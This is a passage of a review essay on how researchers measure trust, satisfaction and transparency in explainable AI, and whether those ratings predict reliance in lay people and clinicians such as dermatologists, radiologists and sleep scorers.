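Scharowski and colleagues note that Hoffman and colleagues published no evidence of validity for the trust scale. The satisfaction scale started with more evidence. Wijekoon and colleagues report that experts in explainable AI judged whether its items were relevant, and that pilot studies tested its construct validity and whether its scores distinguished things that ought to differ. They mention no large confirmatory analysis. There is therefore some evidence that a high score reflects satisfaction, but it isn't clear whether the items on detail, usefulness and accuracy measure one kind of satisfaction or several.

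The System Causability Scale has less evidence of validity. According to Wijekoon and colleagues, its validation consists of one small pilot study in medicine. It is modelled on a questionnaire that was meant to be quick, and *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI* (2025) says both questionnaires put brevity ahead of validity.

Wijekoon and colleagues took more care with their own XEQ scale. They used the content validity ratio, which is normally calculated as

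CVR = (number of experts who find the item relevant − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts. If ten of their thirteen experts had found an item relevant, its ratio would be 3.5/6.5, or .54. The ratio is 1 if all the experts agree that the item is relevant and 0 if only half of them do. The experts also rated how clear each item was and suggested rewording for relevant items that weren't clear.

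The pilot study with good and deliberately poor designs also examined internal consistency, construct validity and test-retest reliability (how closely people's scores match when they answer a second time). The deliberately poor designs, like the videos, were an easy test. Experts in explainable AI can also agree that an item is relevant even if a loan applicant reads it differently.

### A good fit under a doubtful name

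The feature understandability scales were developed more thoroughly. The researchers interviewed six experts, ran focus groups with five lay people and asked 89 more to comment on the wording. In August 2025, 1,440 online participants rated features from hiring, medicine and lending, such as a credit score and a cancer stage. The researchers used half of the participants' ratings to find the scales' structure and the other half to test it. The 2024 trust study did not do this.

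Both scales had two factors, one for understanding a feature and how it is measured, and one for understanding its relation to the outcome. The RMSEA was .051 and the CFI .99 for features with categories, and .081 and .97 for numerical features. A single-factor model fit far worse, with an RMSEA of .160 for categories and .260 for numbers. The researchers set their RMSEA limit at .08, citing a 1999 paper by Hu and Bentler. Scharowski and colleagues cite the same paper for a limit of .06, so a questionnaire can pass under one limit and fail under the other. The numerical scale narrowly misses even the looser limit, though its developers call the fit acceptable.

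The three items on the outcome are a bigger problem. They ask whether the feature is important for the outcome, whether a model should use it and whether its influence is fair. A loan officer may understand what a postcode is and think it unfair to refuse loans because of one. She would get a low score for understandability because she disapproves of its use, and no fit index can detect this. The researchers had rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness and bias because it wasn't about understanding, but they kept an item about fairness.

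The study also had no knowledge test, so it can't show whether people who agreed that they knew what "neoplasm stage" measures really did.

### Transparency of a process that didn't exist

The TechTra scales measure how transparent a product seems (TechTra-P) and how transparent people want it to be (TechTra-N), with ten parallel items each. Hein and colleagues chose the items using 191 people's ratings of a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They then had 23 user experience professionals try the scales, and finally tested them with 73 people who met a robot.

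Alpha for the finished scales was .87 and .93 among the professionals, and .91 and .79 in the robot study. Hein and colleagues analysed the structure only with principal component analysis, which condenses the answers into a few summary scores but doesn't test a stated model. Their evidence for a single dimension is therefore weaker than the evidence for the structure of Hoffman's trust scale. None of their three samples is large.

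In the robot study, the robot guessed each participant's age and named a plant. It also told some participants how it had done so. Those who heard the explanation rated the robot's transparency at 4.69 out of 7, and the others at 3.96, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. This is a better test than the videos, because people took part in the conversation and the two conditions differed only in the explanation.

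But the robot hadn't estimated anyone's age. A hidden operator controlled it and had it say the age that the participant had given on a form, plus one year. Perceived transparency rose even though the explanation was fictional. Hein and colleagues say that their scales measure experience, not whether people have an accurate picture of the technology. The scores fit that definition, but a reader who takes "transparency" to mean that users can see how a system works will misread them.

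In an analysis that included attitudes and experience, people who liked robots gave higher ratings. Attitude accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, compared with about 8% for the explanation. A comparison of two designs therefore needs random assignment and enough people to balance such differences between the groups.

### How to get a high alpha from one question

Cronbach's alpha can reward a questionnaire for repeating itself. If all k items have the same variance and an average correlation of r, the formula simplifies to

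α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose a researcher gives loan officers these four statements:

- I understand how the tool works.
- I comprehend how the tool works.
- It is clear to me how the tool works.
- How the tool works makes sense to me.

If four statements about how well officers understand a tool all amount to one question, the answers will be nearly identical. With an average correlation of .85, Cronbach's alpha is 3.4/3.55, or .96. A second set of four might cover whether officers know which features weigh most, when the tool tends to be wrong, what would change its output and whose records it learned from. An officer may know some of these things and not others, so the average correlation might be .35. Alpha is then 1.4/2.05, or .68, just below the usual minimum of .7. A researcher who judged by alpha alone would keep the first set and discard the second, even though only the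 second covers the subject.

Worked backwards from alpha, the formula gives an average correlation between items of about .80 for the six trust items that Scharowski and colleagues kept (alpha .96) and about .70 for Hoffman's eight items (alpha .95). Combining good and bad systems inflated these figures. Even so, the statements that people can trust the AI, are confident in it, and find it reliable and dependable mean nearly the same thing. The feature understandability scales were developed by dropping items that correlated above .80 with each other, and the highest correlation in the final scales was about .75. A questionnaire with more varied items can show more about why people distrust a system, even if its alpha is lower.

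### Faults in everyday use

Many studies have a more basic problem, which is that they use untested questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues describe home-made scales and single questions as common ways of measuring trust. Hein and colleagues found the same for transparency, which researchers often measure with one item or a mixture of borrowed and invented ones. Such a measure usually appears in only one study, so researchers can't compare its results with those of other studies. They also can't calculate internal consistency from a single question or use it to separate trust from distrust. If an officer misreads the question, there are no other answers to offset the error.

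Researchers who use an established scale often alter it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues (2021) that more than half of publications change the original questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such changes can matter because other research has found that the name of a technology affects how people judge it. Scharowski and colleagues also replaced "system" and "tool" with "AI", so their fit statistics apply to that wording. A bank that writes "the credit model" instead would have to check the fit again.

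Most studies of trust in AI don't report the quality of their questionnaire, according to the same review by Vereschak and colleagues. Readers need this information because an unreliable questionnaire hides real relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Hein and colleagues found almost no link between perceived transparency and people's enjoyment of hard thinking, but their short questionnaire on that enjoyment had a reliability (alpha) of only .59. The square root of .59 is .77, so even with a perfectly reliable transparency scale, a true correlation of .20 would have come out as about .15. Hein and colleagues reported the alpha, so readers can allow for it. When a paper leaves it out, readers can't tell whether a weak correlation reflects a weak relationship or an unreliable questionnaire.

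Researchers also rarely ask about distrust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Ueno and colleagues (2022) that only 6% of papers on people and AI measure and report it. Without a distrust score, readers can't tell whether people are wary of a bad AI or just unenthusiastic about it.

### What would settle the matter

The evidence so far comes mostly from online participants judging systems that they didn't need. Tests with people who use a system for their work would show whether the same factors appear when trust has consequences. These tests would need fewer people than the 1,485 in the video study. Scharowski and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of at least ten, and ideally twenty, participants per quantity that the model estimates. Their ten-item version of Jian's scale requires estimating 21 quantities, so it needs 210 to 420 people. Hoffman's eight items require 16, so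 they need 160 to 320. One bank may not have that many loan officers, but several banks could use the same wording and pool their answers.

The structure should also stay the same across tasks. This property, called measurement invariance, requires each item to relate to trust in the same way in every setting. Suppose officers who trust a credit model call it dependable, but people who trust a car use the word only for its brakes. The two groups' average scores would not be comparable, even if the questionnaire had a high alpha in each group. The four videos are a start, but Scharowski and colleagues compared only how well the model fitted each one, not whether the items had equal weights. They suggest medical diagnosis and content recommendation as further settings.

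The hardest test of a trust questionnaire is whether its scores predict behaviour. A bank could adapt the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose for warranted trust, making the model worse for a random half of its officers and giving everyone the questionnaire before and after. Trust scores should fall in the group with the worse model, and within each group the officers with lower scores should overrule the model more often. A separate distrust score would be useful if it predicted something that the trust score didn't, such as how often officers opened the file to check the model's reasons. Otherwise, researchers could drop it, even if a factor analysis had clearly separated the two.

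## Do trust and satisfaction ratings predict what people do?

If trust and satisfaction ratings predicted what people do, they would save a bank a lot of work. To find out whether loan officers follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, the bank needs many old loans with known outcomes, whereas an officer can rate eight statements about trust in two minutes. Some researchers treat trust ratings as a forecast of behaviour, and others count how often people follow a machine and call the result trust.

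Whether trust and satisfaction ratings predict what people do depends on the comparison. Researchers can test whether officers who trust the model more than their colleagues also follow it more, whether the display that officers rate highest leads to the best decisions, or whether a single officer follows the model more when she trusts it more. They get quite different results for these comparisons.

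### Do more trusting people follow the machine more?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews research on automation that measured both trust and dependence, which AI researchers usually call reliance. The average correlation across people was low, so those who trusted a machine more did not necessarily use it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives an average correlation of 0.15, which means trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. With that correlation, the more trusting person would use the machine more in about 55 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, compared with 50 if trust and use were unrelated.

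The thesis gives the average correlation as 0.15 in one place and 0.13 in another, but the difference hardly matters. The 25 correlations in its table, drawn from ten papers, average about 0.145, or about 0.165 when weighted by number of participants.

The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight of the 25 are negative. Some of this spread is noise. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with only six people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. The largest sample, 360 people, gave a correlation of 0.30 for a system that did less of the work and 0.09 for one that did more. The average may be slightly too high, because researchers don't always publish weak results. Patton points to one paper that reported the value of its significant correlation but not of its nonsignificant one.

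Trust was more closely related to where people looked. In eye-tracking studies, people who trusted the automation more checked it less (average correlation −0.31). Patton suggests that such monitoring may be the best behavioural sign of trust. An officer who trusts the model would plausibly spend less time checking it, but the figure comes from only two studies with 41 people in total.

These studies covered automation in general, such as alarms and detection aids. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested the link with a simulated AI and 223 dermatologists. The doctors rated each of 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating, without an explanation, and could move the slider. The AI was wrong about five of the images.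 The doctors also rated their trust in it on five items.

Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far participants moved towards the AI's rating, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. That is stronger than the average correlation for older automation but still weak.

Küper and colleagues also write that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR (how often people switch to right advice) and 21% in RSR (how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice). If so, trust would predict good reliance much better than it predicts reliance in general. The figures are almost certainly a mistake. In a regression with one predictor,

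share of variance explained = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

The article gives F values of 13.9 and 10.2 with 222 degrees of freedom, so the shares of variance explained are 5.9% and 4.4%. The square roots of those shares are 0.24 and 0.21, which suggests that the article reports correlations as percentages of variance.

### A correlation that changes sign

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a stronger link in *Show me the evidence*, but their numbers are inconsistent. They asked 208 online participants to judge eight claims, such as that a scone can provide a third of a person's daily calories. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty and two pieces of evidence they could open. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got only a restatement of the verdict and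 the certainty. Participants either used the model's verdict or chose to do more research. At the end they rated ten statements about trust.

Across all 208 people, trust correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the AI's verdicts. Within each group, however, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 among people given uncertainty explanations, −0.17 among those given verdict explanations and −0.35 among those given neither.

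Pooling groups can reverse a correlation. Suppose that within each of three banks, officers who trust the model more follow it slightly less, but officers at one bank trust and follow it much more than those at the other two. Trust and following would then be positively correlated across all the officers. The groups in the fact-checking study were too similar for this to have happened. Average trust was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants used 52%, 58% and 54% of the verdicts. Differences this small could add almost nothing to the overall correlation.

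A simple sign error doesn't explain the conflict either, because correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 in groups with such similar averages would combine to roughly 0.3, not 0.425. Warren and colleagues offer no explanation. Perhaps they coded the choices differently in the two analyses, but only the raw data could show that. Until this is resolved, the 0.425 correlation is weak evidence that trusting people follow AI more.

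*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a thesis that reprints the same study as a chapter, so its figure of 0.43 doesn't confirm the article's result. The thesis treats the ratings as people's reports of their own reliance, while the article calls them trust. The two are easy to confuse because some of the questionnaire's statements are about the AI's honesty and its developers' good intentions, while others are about whether people would feel comfortable acting on its information. Agreeing with the second kind is close to predicting one's own behaviour.

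### Does the best-rated explanation work best?

Designers usually care more about which display to build than about which officers are trusting. If the display with the best ratings also led to the best decisions, they could choose a display from questionnaire ratings alone.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed in an online experiment where they made decisions with an AI's help. In another online experiment, people did a proxy task, predicting the AI's decision. Results from the proxy task did not predict results from the decision task either. Researchers who want to replace a decision task with a prediction test or a questionnaire therefore need evidence that the substitute predicts performance on the decision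 task.

The fact-checking study allows a similar comparison, and the conflicting correlations don't affect it.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | Restatement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
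| Difference, in points | 37 | 39 | 37 |

Participants rated verdict explanations significantly more useful and helpful than a restatement, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. The difference in the last row measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, and it was almost the same in all three groups. A team that chose by ratings would have picked the verdict explanation without improving accuracy.

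After each claim, participants rated how useful the explanation was, and they still gave higher ratings on average when the AI was right (5.30) than when it was wrong (4.56). They could check the evidence before answering, so they had often noticed that something was wrong. But they gave the rating after deciding whether to use the verdict, and may have rated an explanation as useful because they had just acted on it.

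Trust ratings predict behavior better when the systems being compared differ in quality. Patton and Wickens found that trust and dependence both rose with reliability in experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Average trust can therefore distinguish a good system from a bad one, as it did with the videos of chatbots and cars, even if it is a poor predictor of which person will use the system most. But trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, so if a better model noticeably raises officers' trust, the bank should expect a smaller change in what they do. These findings don't help much in choosing between two explanations of the same model.

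### Asking just before the decision

Timing may be part of the problem, since most researchers ask about trust only once, at the end. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again and learned the right answer before rating their trust. Sixty lay people answered science questions, half of them with an overconfident AI, and 20 doctors recruited online diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

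Srinivasan and Thomason compared each trust rating with the person's next decision, excluding problems where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

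Correlations this high can be consistent with the 0.15 because the two measure different things. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating, calculated the share of switches at each rating, and correlated the ratings with the shares. Averaging removes most of the noise in single decisions. Suppose people switch 20% of the time when their trust is 0, and 5 percentage points more often for each step up, reaching 70% at 10. The eleven averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But each decision is either a switch or not, and if all the ratings are equally common, the correlation between rating and single decision is only about 0.32.

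The averages also combine different people. Someone who always trusts the AI contributes many decisions at level 9, and a sceptic contributes many at level 2. The pattern could arise even if nobody changed their behaviour when their own trust changed. Ruling this out would require comparing each person's decisions when their trust was high with their decisions when it was low.

Their later experiments give better evidence that the ratings are useful. When people rated their trust at 4 or lower, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When they rated it above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote both. Compared with showing neither, the supporting explanations raised final accuracy by 10 to 19% when trust was low, and the reasons for doubt raised it by 8 to 20% when trust was high. Showing explanations on every problem worked less well.

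This suggests that a trust rating can show when someone needs help. But no group got the same number of explanations at random moments. People may have read the explanations more carefully because they were rare, and in that case using the ratings to time them would have made little difference.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to work out people's trust from their behaviour. None of the rules and trained models they tested could accurately identify moments of low and high trust. A bank therefore can't assume that records of its officers' decisions show how much they trusted the AI.

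### Why an attitude and an act come apart

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that Lee and See never expected trust alone to determine reliance, since workload and self-confidence matter too. Experiments on automation give some idea of how these factors affect reliance.

Patton describes an experiment in which people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell. They were probably too busy to check. An officer who has to finish 40 applications by five o'clock may likewise accept the model's decisions without trusting them.

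People who trust a model may still not use it if they are more confident in their own judgment. Suppose an officer rates her trust in the model at 4 out of 5 and her confidence in her own judgment at 5, while a colleague rates them 3 and 2. The first officer trusts the model more but has less reason to use it. In Patton's simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray with only 18 people, trust alone correlated with use at about −0.2. Both experiments suggest that a trust questionnaire should also ask people how well they think they would do alone. Self-confidence can also mislead, because people often overestimate their own ability.

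Küper and colleagues expected trust to matter less when a dermatologist was confident in her first answer, but found no evidence of this. However, they inferred her confidence from how close her answer was to the end of the slider instead of asking her. A doctor can think a lesion is almost certainly malignant and still doubt her own ability to judge lesions.

Relying on a system can also lead people to trust it. Thomas Sheridan, an early researcher on automation, suggested in 1989 that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. An officer whose manager insists that she follow the model may decide that it deserves her trust. If she reports that trust in a questionnaire at the end of a study, the researcher could mistake it for the reason she followed the model.

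Measurement error in the behaviour also weakens the correlation. A general rating of trust should correlate with a person's behaviour over many decisions rather than with any single one, and many studies record too few decisions. In the dermatology study, only about six images per doctor counted towards RAIR, and only two or three towards RSR. A doctor who switched on one of the six would have a RAIR of 17%, and one who switched on two would have 33%, although the difference could be luck. If the reliability of such a score were 0.5 and that of the questionnaire 0.9, a true correlation of 0.36 would come out as 0.24. Correcting for the error would raise the share of variation that trust explains from about 6% to 13%, but most of the variation would still have other causes.

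### Following more is not following well

These replies explain why trust might predict reliance only weakly. But even if trust predicted reliance perfectly, higher trust could mean only that a bank's officers follow more advice, when the bank needs them to follow the right advice.

Suppose five officers each judge 100 old loans before seeing a model's advice. Each officer judges 70 correctly, and so does the model. The officer and the model are both right on 50 loans and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, and each is right on 20 of those. The officers then rate their trust from 1 to 5, see the advice and decide again, changing their answers only where they disagreed with the model.

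| Officer's trust | Switches to right advice (of 20) | Switches to wrong advice (of 20) | Total switches | RAIR | RSR | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 72 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 76 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 76 |
| 5 | 17 | 15 | 32 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 72 |

Each extra point of trust goes with exactly six more switches, so the correlation between trust and following the model is 1. The correlation between trust and the number of right answers is 0, because the more trusting officers accept more good advice and more bad advice, and the gains and losses cancel out. A researcher who reported only the total switches, or only RAIR, would conclude that the questionnaire works perfectly. But the bank couldn't use the questionnaire to find its best decision-makers, who gave ratings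 of 2 and 4.

The correlation between trust and accuracy also depends on how good the model is. Suppose the officers switch at the same rates, but the model is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. Trust would correlate at about 0.9 with right answers, because following the model would usually be the right choice. If the model were right in only 10 of the 40, the correlation would be about −0.9. The officers would be equally good at recognising good advice in both cases. A positive correlation between trust and performance may therefore mean only that the AI was more accurate than the people.

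Real data show the same pattern. In the dermatology study, trust raised RAIR and lowered RSR. If the article's slopes are in raw units, as their size suggests, one more point of trust on the five-point scale went with a RAIR 5 percentage points higher and an RSR 7 percentage points lower. For an average doctor judging 24 images, that means about 0.3 more right answers from good advice and 0.2 fewer because of bad advice, a net gain of roughly one right answer for every eight doctors. Even this small gain depends on the AI having been right on about 79% of the images, when the doctors alone were right on about 64%. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants also accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones when they had more trust.

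Trust would predict appropriate reliance if it rose and fell with the AI's accuracy from case to case, a property Lee and See call resolution. A single rating for the whole system can't show this. A rating for each application could, but then the researcher is asking how likely the model is to be right about that applicant, which tests judgment more than it measures trust.

### A design that would settle it

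Making the model worse for a random half of the officers, as suggested earlier, would show whether trust and reliance both respond to a change in the model's quality. To find out whether ratings predict behaviour, the bank would also have to collect each rating before the behaviour it is meant to predict.

Suppose each loan officer judges 200 old loans with known outcomes, in ten blocks of 20, and rates her trust in the model before each block. The researcher then analyses the link between trust and behaviour in two ways. One analysis compares officers with one another, using each officer's average trust and average behaviour. The other compares each officer with herself, using how far her trust in each block was above or below her own average. The studies so far suggest that the link could be weak in the first analysis and stronger in the second.

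The trust rating should also improve predictions of the officer's next decisions, compared with using only her switching in the previous block. If it doesn't, the questionnaire adds nothing for a bank that already keeps records. A small group of officers should never see the trust question, in case asking about trust makes them more careful.

The main outcome should be how well officers separate good advice from bad, measured by d′ or by the cost of their final decisions. If officers disagreed with the model as often as in the invented example, each would have about 80 disagreements in 200 loans, and the model would be right in half of them. RAIR and RSR would then each be based on about 40 cases instead of six or fewer.

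A study testing whether ratings predict behavior needs about 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, and about 135 for a correlation of 0.24. Several of the experiments in Patton's table had fewer than 30 participants.

Testing whether ratings can be used to choose between displays takes a different study, because each display counts as one data point. With three displays, the rankings by rating and by performance will match by chance one time in six. About 20 displays would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.6 between average rating and average performance. No single team is likely to build that many, but many teams already collect both kinds of data on two or three displays. Patton had to leave out many papers because they didn't report the statistics she needed. She asks researchers to publish trust and behaviour together, with means and standard deviations,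 even when their study isn't about the link between them.

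## Do results with lay participants hold for clinicians and other experts?

Most of the teams that could pool their data in this way recruit lay people, as Raees and Papangelis found in their review of reliance studies. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which only about 5% of evaluations had real users do their real work. This is largely because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. Researchers can recruit online workers by the hundred, but Kraft and colleagues paid eight professional sleep scorers 300 euros each, and many others declined, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away expert knowledge.

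One argument for using lay participants is that the studies are about general psychology. A doctor can also overestimate her understanding, get tired or accept an answer because it looks right. Some tasks, such as judging a beer review, don't require professional expertise, and some systems are meant for lay people. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 80 psychology undergraduates played patients of a diagnostic AI that misdiagnosed them at first. If the system is meant for patients, students are closer to its real users than doctors are, although these students weren't ill.

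Results with lay participants may not hold for experts, who have knowledge that lets them check an explanation and habits that may stop them from doing so. Knowledge alone could change the results in either direction. Checking an AI's answer saves time only when it is quick compared with solving the case, and expertise speeds up both. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of chest X-rays and marks the spot behind each diagnosis. Checking the spot then saves time only if it takes less than 80% of the time needed to read the X-ray alone. An emergency doctor who needs five minutes to read an X-ray alone and two minutes to check the spot saves time, because the limit is four minutes. A radiologist who needs 60 seconds alone and 50 to check does not, because the limit is 48 seconds. A crowd worker may be unable to check the spot at all. The people who gain most might therefore know enough to understand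 the mark but not enough to find the spot quickly themselves.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were residents. The intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. The emergency doctors imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model ranked as high-risk.

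The doctors saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had led to the prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgment, especially when they disagreed with the model. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what it had left out, such as part of a patient's history. They could accept a less accurate model if they knew why it fell short. Showing similar past cases, as the IBM researchers recommended for loan officers, didn't appeal to the doctors for urgent work, but they thought it could help with a difficult diagnosis.

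One junior doctor said they could still use an unexplained number but would give it less weight than one they understood. If doctors do this in practice, explanations should make them follow a model more, but interviews can't show whether they would do so only when the model is right. The ten doctors interviewed were a convenience sample and already knew about machine-learning tools.

### Choosing antidepressants

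Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. The clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, five times without advice and 12 times with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it wrong in four of the 12 cases. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best), and a clinician's score for each choice was the rating of the chosen drug.

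Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always followed it. Correct advice raised their score by 0.027, which was not statistically significant, and wrong advice lowered it by a significant 0.058. Correct advice was twice as common, so the two effects cancelled almost exactly. In the hotel-review studies, by contrast, lay people's accuracy moved most of the way from their own level to the AI's.

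Some advice came with no explanation and some with one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes,
- four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction,
- prescribing rules from two specialists, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

None of them significantly changed the scores when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the four items scored 0.262, significantly below their score without any advice. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent over-reliance. The data support this, but they don't show that this explanation lowered scores more than wrong advice alone, because clinicians who saw only the wrong advice scored 0.298 and the margins of error of the two scores overlap widely.

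Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. Oddly, greater familiarity went with higher ratings of how useful the advice was (r = 0.32). It also went with more confidence (r = 0.13) and worse choices (r = −0.19). A researcher who had only the usefulness ratings would have expected the clinicians most familiar with machine learning to follow the advice more often.

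The recruiting may explain part of this pattern. Jacobs and colleagues advertised on social media for two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Participants gave their job titles on an online form, which is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks. A fifth of them said they were extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for psychiatrists in 2019. If some people clicked through the questions carelessly and rated everything highly, that would produce these correlations.

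### Reading chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors with different training on the same cases. The 222 participants were radiologists or physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They saw eight X-rays, each with a patient description and a suggested diagnosis, and the researchers could analyse six of them. Some X-rays had marks showing where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a radiologist.

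Marks improved accuracy by 5.7% for the non-radiologists and by 3.4% for the radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, and the article's title is based on it. But significance in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The p-values (0.042 and 0.120) imply that the true difference between the gains, estimated at 2.3 points, could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +9. The regression also had no term for whether marks helped one group more than the other. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably too. The study is good evidence that marks can help doctors who don't specialise in X-rays, but it only weakly supports the claim that radiologists need them less.

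The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the advice was always correct. A mark that only made doctors more likely to follow the advice would also have raised their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice, and it acknowledges that real systems make errors that could impair people's performance.

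In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a deliberately biased model. The model made their diagnoses worse, and explanations did not undo the harm.

### Melanoma and brain scans

Experts' knowledge can also mislead them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that classifies a mole as a melanoma and highlights its lower left part. A dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that the system used it. But the highlight shows only which area the system relied on, and the system may have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in that area. A lay person couldn't make this mistake in the same way, because she wouldn't recognise the suspicious feature.

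Chanda and colleagues built a system whose explanations are more precise and specific to dermatology. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part. The explanations significantly increased their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with an AI that gave no explanations. The summary of the results doesn't list accuracy among the gains from explanations.

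A follow-up experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations. With equal numbers of each, that is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The dermatologists also looked longer or more often at parts of the image when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. If disagreeing is tiring, a dermatologist at the end of a long clinic may disagree less often than one in a study.

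The gain for neurosurgeons was smaller. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a map also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The three conditions came in that order, so practice could also account for some of the improvement.

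The same review covers an experiment with 118 participants who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations did significantly better than LIME and another highlighting method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The two studies are not enough to conclude that lay people benefit from explanations and neurosurgeons don't, because the lay participants rated explanations while the neurosurgeons made diagnoses. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, including these two.

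### Eight sleep scorers

Kraft and colleagues measured both ratings and performance among eight expert sleep scorers doing their own kind of work. Sleep scorers look through overnight recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain activity, and doctors use the counts to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. All eight scorers had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and more than half had over ten.

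Each scorer reviewed about three hours of sleep recordings from each of four patients. For two patients, scorers had the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they first marked arousals without the AI, then revised their work with it as a quality check. In each pair, the AI was a black box for one patient and came with explanations for the other. The explanations showed the AI's confidence at each moment, its threshold for suggesting an arousal and the signals that most influenced a suggestion.

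On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers on average rated their trust in the AI with explanations at 8.8, slightly above their confidence in their own manual scoring (8.4) and further above their trust in the black box (7.3). The 8.4 needs some caution, since Kraft and colleagues also give it as the rating for confidence in the web application, and both may come from one question.

| | Black box | With explanations |
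| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Ease of checking the AI (1 to 10) | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Accuracy (F1), AI from the start | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy (F1), AI as quality check | 0.52 | 0.59 |
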